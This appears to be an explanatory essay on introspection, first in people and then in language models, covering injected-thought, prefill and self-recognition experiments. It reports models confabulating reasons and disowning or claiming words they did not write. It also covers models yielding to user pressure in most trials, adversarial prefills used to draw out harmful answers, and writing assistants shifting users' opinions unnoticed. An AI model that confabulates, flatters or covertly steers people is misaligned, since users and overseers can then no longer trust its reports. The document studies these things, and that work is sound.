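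The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. It is common knowledge that good credentials make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, under which a person's report must be more accurate than an observer's guess. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may be right, but an observer could have guessed that reason.

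The correlations are less precise than they look, because each is based on the average effects of only five details. Averages can also hide differences between people, so some readers may have known what influenced them even though the group as a whole did not. The experiment is good evidence that people often rely on shared theories, but weaker evidence that they have no other source of information.

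### The chicken and the shovel

The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga studied people who could not have known the real reason for some of their choices. Surgeons had cut their corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. When a patient looks straight ahead, a picture flashed on the left reaches only the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand but usually can't speak. A picture flashed on the right reaches the left half, which can speak.

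In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient known as P.S. a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right. They asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which suited the snow, and his right hand pointed to a chicken. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had seen the claw and both choices, but not the snow.

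Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. P.S. claimed his left hand's choice of a shovel as his own and gave a reason for it, but Mrs GP, the woman with anarchic hand syndrome, disowned what her left hand did. Perhaps this was because P.S. could fit the shovel with what he knew, while grabbing her brother's ice cream went against what Mrs GP wanted.

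The case shows that a person can give a fluent explanation without access to the true one, but not that people with intact brains usually do this, because their speech areas normally receive the information that surgery had cut off from the patient's.

People with other kinds of brain damage give more ambiguous explanations. *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction* (Madary, 2022) describes a patient with utilization behaviour, a disorder in which people automatically use objects put in front of them. After an examiner offered him three pairs of glasses, he was wearing all three, one on top of another. Such patients say they thought they had to use the objects. They are right that the examiner's offer prompted them, but probably wrong that they were just complying, because they still use the objects when told not to.

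### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked healthy people which of two photographed faces was more attractive. They sometimes used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, as Wenbin Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), and many confidently gave detailed reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. This effect is called choice blindness.

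Hall and colleagues later did the same with moral and political opinions by secretly reversing people's answers to a survey. People noticed the change more often, in 33 to 50 per cent of cases, but some defended the opposite of what they had said. A mistaken belief about one's own choice can also become partly true, because preferences can shift to match it. People who had defended a swapped face tended to prefer it in later choices, and reversed political answers shifted how people intended to vote.

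Wu showed 50 people 20 pairs of AI-written answers each and asked them to pick the better answer in each pair. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. People failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none of their four. Wu also tried a version of the test on language models.

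| What the justification did | Number out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 |
| Described the original answer | 69 |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 |
| Was too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

Only the 42 justifications of the swapped answer are clear confabulations. In one, a person who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star was shown a different, partly wrong answer and praised it as specific and accurate. The people who wrote the 69 justifications that matched the original answer may have relied on memory without carefully reading the page. One of them praised a detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the answer they had originally chosen. These people overlooked the swap, but the reasons they gave could well have been the real ones.

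Other features of the experiment make the 91 per cent figure look worse than it is. Participants' choices agreed with earlier raters' only 56 per cent of the time, so the options in many pairs were probably about evenly matched. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it and kept quiet, as paid online workers might, or realized only when asked. Language models also did most of the sorting into categories, though people checked the results.

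Participants also had to justify 300 choices that nobody had swapped. If they accepted all 300 as their own, the figure would correspond in signal detection theory to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.6 and a bias (c) of about −2.1, with the usual correction for perfect scores. Participants would then have a very strong bias towards "mine" but still some ability to tell swapped choices from unswapped ones.

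### In defence of verbal reports

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in reply to Nisbett and Wilson that people can reliably report what is in their short-term memory as they speak. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud can say "144, then 720, so 864", and those are the steps she takes. Her reports become less reliable when she has to remember the process later, or when she is asked about something she never attended to. If the answer isn't in her memory, she has to infer it. By this standard, "Why did you choose that pair?" is a poor question, because it requires people to name a cause rather than report what went through their minds. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their experiments didn't rule out accurate reports, for instance from people interrupted in the middle of a choice.

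Ben Newell and David Shanks made a related objection in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). They argued that many experiments use weak tests of awareness. A good test has to be reliable and sensitive, come soon after the choice, and ask about the information that drove it. They doubted that the stocking study met the last requirement. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and switches to each new one unless it seems worse than the last. She will often end up with the pair on the right, but she decides at each step by how good the stockings seem. She would then be right to say that she didn't choose a pair for its position.

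Even so, if the researchers had rearranged the stockings, she would probably have chosen a different pair and praised that pair's quality instead. Her report may describe her thoughts accurately but leave out the effect of the arrangement on her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused introspecting on a decision with knowing what caused it. On that view, the stocking study shows that people often don't know what caused their choices, not that they are wrong about how they deliberated.

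The best evidence in favour of verbal reports comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or between pairs of films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight, w, and scores each option, x, on that attribute:

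value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else 0. A large home with a poor kitchen might score 0.9 for size and 0.1 for the kitchen, for a total of 0.695. A smaller home with a good kitchen might score 0.5 for size and 0.9 for the kitchen, for a total of 0.555, so she would choose the larger one.

Morris and colleagues worked out which attribute weights best explained each person's choices, allowing for shortcuts such as looking at only one attribute. They compared these weights with the ones the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Leaving out people who used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report, lowered these correlations only slightly.

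They also applied a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned more money if they guessed the weights accurately. The average correlation between their guesses and the weights was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' own. This suggests that the choosers knew something the observers could not infer. That knowledge may have come from introspection, but it could also have been private knowledge about themselves, such as how much they would hate living in a small home.

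Experts did not expect people to do so well. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

However, the task made accurate reporting easier, because people saw the attributes written out in a table and had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing. They were also less accurate about their overall strategy than about their weights. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their strategy correctly, compared with about 17 per cent by guessing. The study shows that people can know how much they cared about the features they were comparing, but it doesn't test whether they would notice the effect of an option's position on the screen.

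### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Writing assistants can influence people's opinions by suggesting how to finish a sentence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments, published in March 2026, in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received suggestions from an AI system that the researchers had instructed to take one side. Afterwards, their opinions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without it. Opinions shifted even among people who rejected every suggestion. Yet about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

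People can call a suggestion balanced and still accept that it influenced them, so Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, asked 19 people about that influence more directly. Each person wrote about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that was either for or against it, then watched a replay of the session with an interviewer. One said they hadn't been influenced, since they had turned down some of the suggestions. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

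Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions. People who received critical suggestions from the assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people who received positive ones wrote more about keeping in touch with others. The suggested topics appeared in the essays even when the researchers allowed for text that people had copied directly. Some writers argued against a suggestion but still wrote about its topic.

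Writers felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything, and in that sense they were right. But when a suggestion appears, a writer tends to stop asking herself what she thinks and ask whether she agrees with it. Even if she answers honestly every time, she can end up with an essay she wouldn't otherwise have written, because she doesn't control which ideas she gets to consider. She then wrongly treats her control over the wording as evidence that the ideas were hers.

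The replay did help some people recognize the influence. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. This fits Ericsson and Simon's argument, since the replay showed people information they might have forgotten.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of text they had written with an AI assistant, even when they had asked for its help. They regained some of that sense of ownership when the assistant imitated their style. Writers may find it harder to tell a suggestion in their own style from something they would have written themselves, much as people claimed the replayed circles that happened to match their hand movements. Madary argues more generally that predictable, easy-to-use software makes people feel in control when they are only reacting to what is on the screen.

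People don't always reject an influence once they notice it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write about political issues with and without AI. Readers thought the writers seemed more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these changes, but they still preferred the AI-assisted versions after learning about them. So a writer who keeps an assistant's text may know that it has changed her message and still prefer it.

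### Which causes people notice

People are best at reporting causes that they treated as reasons while choosing. Participants in Morris and colleagues' study compared the sizes of homes because size mattered to them, so they could later say how much it had mattered. People are much worse at noticing causes that determine what they consider, or in what order, such as the arrangement of stockings on a table or the topics an assistant suggests. These causes don't look like reasons, since nobody thinks a pair of stockings is better because it is on the right.

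People also blame outside influences that made no difference, such as a loud saw during a film they disliked, because those influences seem like plausible causes. They therefore give their own judgment too much credit when they overlook an influence that seems irrelevant, and too little when they blame one that only seems important. The experiments don't show which mistake is more common in everyday life, because researchers chose the influences they tested.

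Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help separate self-knowledge from good guessing. Researchers could use subtle visual cues to change how people weigh the attributes of an option, then test whether those people can tell how their choices changed. Participants would have trouble guessing the answer from common theories about choice, because few people would expect the cues to matter.

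## Can a language model tell its own words from words put in its mouth?

Researchers can write words into a language model's turn and then ask whether it meant them, a trick like Wu's swapped answers. With a model, they can also change the computations that came before those words.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried both on several versions of Claude, the language model made by the company Anthropic. The basic experiment has three steps:

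1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asks which word comes to mind.
2. Lindsey prefills the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

The model usually answers, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence about the painting. To make this vector, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. With the vector added, the model more often answered that it had meant to say "bread".

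The model also invented reasons for the word. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes one reply in which the model said it had been thinking of a short story where "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting, then backed away from this explanation as too strange. In another case, it invented a more plausible reason and stuck to it.

Lindsey ran 50 trials per condition, randomly pairing a sentence with a forced word in each trial. The controls tested whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

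| Vector added | Response of Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| None | Usually called the word an accident |
| The forced word, before the reply | Accepted the word more often |
| A different word, before the reply | Accepted the word less often than with the matching vector |
| The forced word, after the reply | No similar effect |

The effect also depended on the layer where the vector was added, and was strongest slightly more than halfway through the network. It did not appear when the vector was added about two thirds of the way through, where Opus 4.1 was best at detecting an injected thought. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for such tasks rather than one general ability to inspect themselves.

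Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other models showed smaller ones. With 50 trials, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Lindsey also compared the models using the layer and strength that worked best for each, which tends to exaggerate effects, but partly corrected for this by measuring each effect against the more demanding of two baselines.

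The results closely resemble those of Wegner and Wheatley's shared-cursor experiment, where a planted idea also matched the event and had more effect when it came before the event than after. The model's mistake is clearer, though, because it contributed nothing to the word "bread", while the students may have helped to stop the cursor. The model also disowned the word by default, and claimed it more often only after Lindsey planted evidence that the model had been about to say it. Claiming the word was then a reasonable inference from false evidence, so it doesn't suggest a general tendency to claim too much.

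Lindsey concludes that the model checks the word against its earlier activations, which hold something like a record of what it was going to produce. Alternatively, the model could reread the conversation and work out afresh what it would have produced. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations, because the vector may have changed how the model later read the sentence, making "bread" look like a natural response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, but a model could do that and still associate the sentence with bread. Lindsey accepts that many possibilities lie between these two explanations.

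### Disowning a reply because of what it says

None of the words in Lindsey's prefill trials were the model's own, so the trials can't show how often a model disowns words it did choose. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten openly available models Lindsey's question about both their own replies and prefilled ones. The prefilled replies answered harmful requests, with opening words forced by the researchers and the rest written by the model. Where the forced opening changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed an average of 25.3 per cent of these replies as intended.

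Qwen3-14B was the best at distinguishing forced replies from its own untouched ones. It claimed 12.7 per cent of the forced replies and about 87 per cent of the untouched ones. In signal detection terms, its d′ was about 2.3, meaning it was fairly sensitive to the difference, and its c was close to 0, meaning it had little bias towards claiming or disowning replies. The smallest models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, either barely distinguished the two kinds or claimed the forced replies more often than the untouched ones.

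But a model can do well on this test without recognizing its own words. The untouched replies to harmful requests were mostly refusals and the forced ones mostly were not, so a model could do well by disowning anything harmful. Several results suggest that some models did this. When the researchers forced a harmless but irrelevant opening instead, the Qwen models claimed forced and untouched replies about equally often. When Meta's models disowned a reply, they most often said that it broke their guidelines. Weakening the models' refusal mechanism also brought the difference in claim rates between forced and untouched replies close to zero, although random changes of the same kind removed part of it too. Google's Gemma models, however, still separated the two kinds of reply when the forced opening was harmless.

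When a model disowns a reply because it is harmful, its denial resembles the excuse of Frankfurt's man who throws the dishes and says he wasn't himself. That may fairly describe what the model stands for, but it doesn't explain what caused the words.

The answers also depended on the question. When Nguyen and colleagues asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three of the Qwen models said no almost every time, whether or not someone had. Qwen3-14B therefore usually denied both that it had meant a forced reply and that anyone had interfered with it, as if it had made the reply by mistake. Training the models to answer correctly whether they had meant a reply improved their answers to that question in most cases, but it did not help with the tampering question. The three models that had given different answers to the tampering question for forced and untouched replies got worse at it.

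### Recognizing one's own writing

A model that sees one of its old texts in a new conversation has no access to its activations from when it wrote the text, so it has to judge from the text alone whether it is the author. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 100 short texts each, then showed all 1,000 texts to every model and asked whether it had written each one. They did the same with longer texts of about 500 words.

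A model that always said no would be right 90 per cent of the time, because nine texts in ten came from other models. On average the models did worse than that, with 82.1 per cent correct for the short texts and 72.3 per cent for the long ones. Their errors went in opposite directions:

- GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed a text, so they disowned nearly everything they had written.
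- GLM claimed nearly half of all the texts, most of which other models had written.
- Gemini said yes to most of the long texts but not to most of the short ones.

These differences are more in bias than in sensitivity. GPT-5's written reasoning on one text shows one possible source of such a bias. GPT-5 leaned towards answering no because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". A model could follow that rule about when to claim authorship regardless of how well it recognized its own writing.

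When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. At least 94 per cent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Their reasoning often linked good writing with these well-known families. So a model could deny writing a text because it thought the text was too good to be its own, without noticing anything about the style.

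Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can tell which words in a single conversation are its own. They collected harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's turn, and later asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier words.

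Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the inserted text looked like its own reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 67.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of foreign passages a model disowns and the share of its own that it accepts. Opus 4.5 accepted all of its own passages, so it must have disowned about 35 per cent of the foreign ones:

(35.2 + 100) / 2 = 67.6

The model never disowned its own words, but it claimed about 65 per cent of the passages that somebody else had written. It caught even fewer insertions of other kinds, down to 9 per cent. Its answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked, and in the most favourable version it caught 95 per cent of the inserted reasoning. Warning models about insertions beforehand also helped them catch more, but they then disowned more of their own words too, so at least part of the gain came from being readier to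 disown any passage.

On longer tasks, models seemed to judge authorship partly by the quality of the work. Wang and colleagues showed them records of attempts to fix software bugs, some their own and some by other models. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. A model that usually succeeds would have some reason to treat a failure as another model's work, so this pattern need not be vanity. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, disowning almost every attempt, including most of its own successful ones.

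No model was consistently good at recognizing its own words. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own software work from other models' quite well but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. Some of the apparent skill came from accidental clues. One program had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answers. Removing them changed how often Opus 4.5 identified the author correctly.

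In another of these tests, researchers replaced some of the assistant's replies in existing conversations, and Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of 14 models. Its score of 0.80 means roughly that, given one original and one replaced reply, it would rank the replaced one as more suspicious 80 per cent of the time. This measure doesn't depend on how suspicious a reply must be before a model disowns it, so a model that disowns nearly everything in one test may still be able to tell replaced replies from original ones. The original replies weren't written by Opus 4.6, so the score shows that it noticed replies that didn't fit but doesn't show that it recognized its own.

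### Growing more confident on one's own text

A model can also react differently to its own writing without anyone asking about it. One sign of this is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 nats. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats, because the next token is nearly certain. A related measure, surprise, applies to the one token that appears and equals −ln p, where p is that token's probability. The likely token has a surprise of 0.03, and each unlikely one has a surprise of 4.61.

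*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that the entropy of post-trained models is three to four times lower on text they wrote than on other text. Some comparisons exaggerate the role of authorship. For example, Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, but web pages also differ from chat replies in subject and format.

For a fairer comparison, five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then processed all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model had just written more predictable prose, its answers would have produced the lowest entropy in all five models. The result was the same when the researchers told every model to answer as a pirate.

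A base model has learned only to predict the next token. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference between its post-trained version's answers and those of other models. It hadn't written any of these answers, though, so a second test is more convincing. G. and Lindsey took OLMo-3 at four stages of its training and tested each version on text that version had written. The base version showed essentially no gap between its own text and other models' text. A gap appeared after the first stage of post-training, but only for text in the assistant's turn, and later stages extended it to text placed elsewhere. The gap also varied with model size, from none in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

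To find out what lowers the entropy, G. and Lindsey added a single token to a text and measured the change. If E is the entropy before the token and S is the token's surprise, the results roughly followed a straight line:

(change in entropy) / E ≈ a × (S − E) / E + b

When a model picks tokens according to its own probabilities, their average surprise equals E, so S − E measures how much more surprising a token was than expected. Tokens that were more surprising than expected raised the entropy, and less surprising ones lowered it. The slope a was similar in every condition. The intercept b was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chats, where the entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Surprise therefore accounts for only part of the effect.

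The researchers also found activation patterns that tracked surprise. Pushing the activations towards the pattern for high surprise raised the entropy, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it, so the signal helps cause the change in confidence.

This resembles the comparator that may help people recognize their own movements. Both involve a prediction, a comparison with what arrives, and a change in what happens next. But the brain's comparator uses a copy of a motor command, which exists only when a person moves. A language model predicts every token in the same way, including the user's, and only the markers between turns indicate who is supposed to have written it. Low surprise therefore doesn't show that the model wrote a text, since a nursery rhyme typed by the user would also be predictable.

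### A separate check for spoken verdicts

G. and Lindsey found that when Llama-3.1-70B has to say whether it wrote something, it uses a different mechanism from the one behind the drop in entropy. They wrote pairs of requests, in which one was open, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the other named a subject, such as haggis. The model answered and then reported whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

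As a model processes a request, it stores numbers for each token and uses them when it writes later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for the open request with those for the request about haggis. This one change produced both kinds of error.

| Who chose the subject of the answer? | Report before the change | Report after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model, which picked another food | Not prefilled (correct) | Prefilled (under-attribution) |
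| The researchers, who prefilled an opening about haggis | Prefilled (correct) | Not prefilled (over-attribution) |

The researchers could make the model disown its own answer in all eight subject areas they tried, though the timing that worked varied. In five areas, they also tested the opposite error, in which the model claims a prefilled answer as its own. Before the change, the model gave the answer "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, this fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

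The change worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict. So the model seems to compare the request with the answer only when it has to report on them. This comparison also doesn't use the surprise signal. When the researchers applied only the part of the change that lay along the patterns for surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same, but the rest of the change alone shifted it as much as the full change had.

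Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants similarly steered their hidden hand to correct a tilted line but could not say which way it had gone. In both cases, different processes adjust the behaviour and produce the report.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored numbers as the model's intent. They have some evidence that post-trained models settle on a subject early. When they collected 50 answers to each open request, the post-trained model kept returning to a few subjects, while the base model's answers varied much more. But the numbers they replaced also held the request. A woman who wrongly remembered being asked about haggis would find it odd that her answer was about pizza, and she might conclude, without consulting her intentions, that someone had changed it.

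### Changing a word while the model is writing

In the experiments so far, researchers asked the model about its words. Cetoli (2026, *Sleight of Word Benchmark*) tested whether models remark on a change without being asked. While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in its answer with a word such as "scarf", and the model had to carry on from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 openly available models in 10,100 trials each, and three other language models classified the replies.

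After a replacement, the average surprise over the next eight tokens rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats. The share of replies containing a remark about the odd word varied widely, from 1 to 46 per cent. It was only 13 per cent for gpt-oss-20B, which had the largest rise in surprise, and highest for Qwen2.5-14B, which had a fairly small rise. Most replies became repetitive or incoherent, or fixated on the odd word.

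Fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted. When models commented on the word, they usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B explained "scarf" as its own attempt at a joke, and Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing "Rowboat" when it had meant to say "That's all!", so both claimed words they had not chosen. Qwen2.5-14B instead mistook the word "doormat" in its own answer for an error in the user's question.

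People make the first of these mistakes too. Some of Lind and colleagues' participants claimed as their own a word they had heard but not said. A slip is also a sensible guess, since people make typing errors far more often than someone else secretly edits their sentences as they write. The models had no reason to suspect an edit, so their not mentioning one doesn't show that they would have failed to identify it if asked. The rise in surprise doesn't show that they detected interference either, because any system that predicts text will do worse after a word that makes no sense.

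### Holding on to an answer

Models can also be wrong about which answer they chose. Wu gave fifteen models a version of the test used on online workers. Each model picked the better of two answers and explained why. The experimenter then thanked it for preferring the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger.

Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent, and were more likely to do so when their preference had been weak. The workers had missed far more of their swaps, but they saw only the swapped answer, while the models could reread their original choice and explanation in the conversation.

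Wu therefore ran the test again with models that had stated their choice without explaining it. DeepSeek-R1 now accepted the false statement in 51.7 per cent of trials, up from 1.5 per cent. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, one accepted it less often, and six hardly ever accepted it in either version. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have relied on its written explanation to identify what it had preferred.

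A model that accepts the false statement may just be agreeing with the user rather than losing track of its choice. In another condition, the experimenter described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change its mind. The median rate of giving in across thirteen models was 91.4 per cent. Models that had firmly corrected a false account of their choice gave up that choice under mild pressure.

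Without such pressure, models tend to stick to an answer that they can see is theirs. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let them answer again, often with advice attributed to a fictitious second model. Sometimes the conversation showed the models their first answer, and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

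Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5 per cent of the time when it couldn't. When it could see its first answer and the advice it was given agreed or was blank, it never changed its answer. Seeing the answer also made it more confident, although the answer gave it no new evidence because it had just worked it out from the same question. This comparison alone can't show whether the model kept its answer because it was its own or was influenced by any answer in the conversation.

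The same models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers. Kumaran and colleagues compared the models' confidence with what it should have been, given their first estimate and the adviser's stated accuracy. Opposing advice changed the models' confidence much more than supporting advice did. A model can therefore favor its own answer too strongly when it meets no objection, yet still abandon that answer too readily when an adviser disagrees.

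## Can a language model report what drives its answers?

A language model that can correctly report which answer it chose may still be unable to report why. When asked for a reason, it can construct a plausible one from what its training data says about how people and machines decide, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought their shoppers did from what they had learned. Researchers can test such reports by introducing a cause through the prompt or the model's activations and checking whether the model mentions it.

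### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: this dependence runs inside the network, not through text the model has already written and can read back.
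4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about the state, for instance that a thought is out of place, before it puts the state into words.

If a model says it is a transformer (the usual type of language model), its statement is accurate, but it is ungrounded if the model only learned the sentence in training. If someone steers a model into talking constantly about bread, the model can notice this from its own replies. Anyone else who read them could notice it too, so the model's report fails the third criterion.

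The fourth criterion is harder to test. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about and adds a vector for "love" to its activations. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the vector then makes "love" the most likely next word. The report is true and has an internal cause, but the model may not have recognized anything before producing the word. Lindsey has no direct evidence that any model meets this criterion, and relies on questions that a model can't answer just by naming the concept.

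### Noticing an injected thought

In Lindsey's main test, the user tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on half the trials. The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On injection trials, Lindsey adds a vector for one of 50 random words, made the same way as the vector for "bread" in the prefill experiment. The model succeeds only if it reports a thought before mentioning the concept, names the right concept, and stays coherent.

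Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to detect an injection in the 100 control trials without one.

If we treat "I detect no injected thought" as a claim that the current state is the model's own, Opus 4.1 claimed all of its undisturbed states and up to 80 per cent of the disturbed ones. With the usual correction for perfect scores, d′ is about 1.7 and c is about −1.7, which means moderate sensitivity and a strong bias towards "mine". These figures are rough because trials in which the model detected an injection but named the wrong concept count as misses.

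The model usually failed to detect weak injections. Sometimes it denied detecting anything but mentioned the concept anyway. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean was calm. Strong injections disrupted its answers, so that with "dust" it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer, the model denied any injection, used the word mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. That last report fails the internality criterion because the model could have based it on reading its own words.

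To check whether an injection just makes a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. The model might also have said it detected an injection only because that let it talk about the concept. But when Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the model still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

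Opus 4.1 did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the set-up. Asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 42 per cent of the time with an injection and 20 per cent without, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognized the concept as something odd in its own processing. The explanation had specified what kind of cause to look for, which users rarely do when they ask a model to explain itself.

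### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Noticing that a concept has been injected and naming that concept are largely separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives the rates for the best layer in each case, excluding incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
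|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3 per cent of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, as when someone who can't quite recall "violin" says "cello".

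Wrong guesses also came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came as late as the 43rd word on average for one layer. In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the model began to answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the injected concept much less when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. The model therefore seems to name the concept correctly largely because the vector pushes it towards the word as it writes, the problem Lindsey illustrated with "love".

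Even the detections partly reflect a general readiness to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at that setting it reported injected thoughts more often than it made any of these absurd claims, so the readiness to say yes doesn't explain the whole result.

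Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how detection works inside Gemma 3 27B. They looked for features, which are recurring patterns in a network's activity, that affected whether the model answered yes or no. Their account has three steps:

1. When nothing unusual is happening, "gate" features are active and push the answer towards "no".
2. An injected vector excites some of a very large number of "evidence carrier" features, each sensitive to disturbances in particular directions.
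3. These features turn the gates down, so the model can answer "yes".

Different concepts activate different carriers but act on the same gates, which would explain how a model can detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. Resetting the gates to their undisturbed level during injections cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. To test naming separately, the researchers prefilled the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought. Resetting the gates then lowered the rate of correct names only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

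The default "no" comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought in 42.3 per cent of control trials, which had no injection, and about as often in trials that had one, so its reports didn't distinguish the two. The developers of another model, OLMo, have published versions from each stage of training. Its false alarms fell to nearly zero only after a stage that trains the model to prefer the better of two answers.

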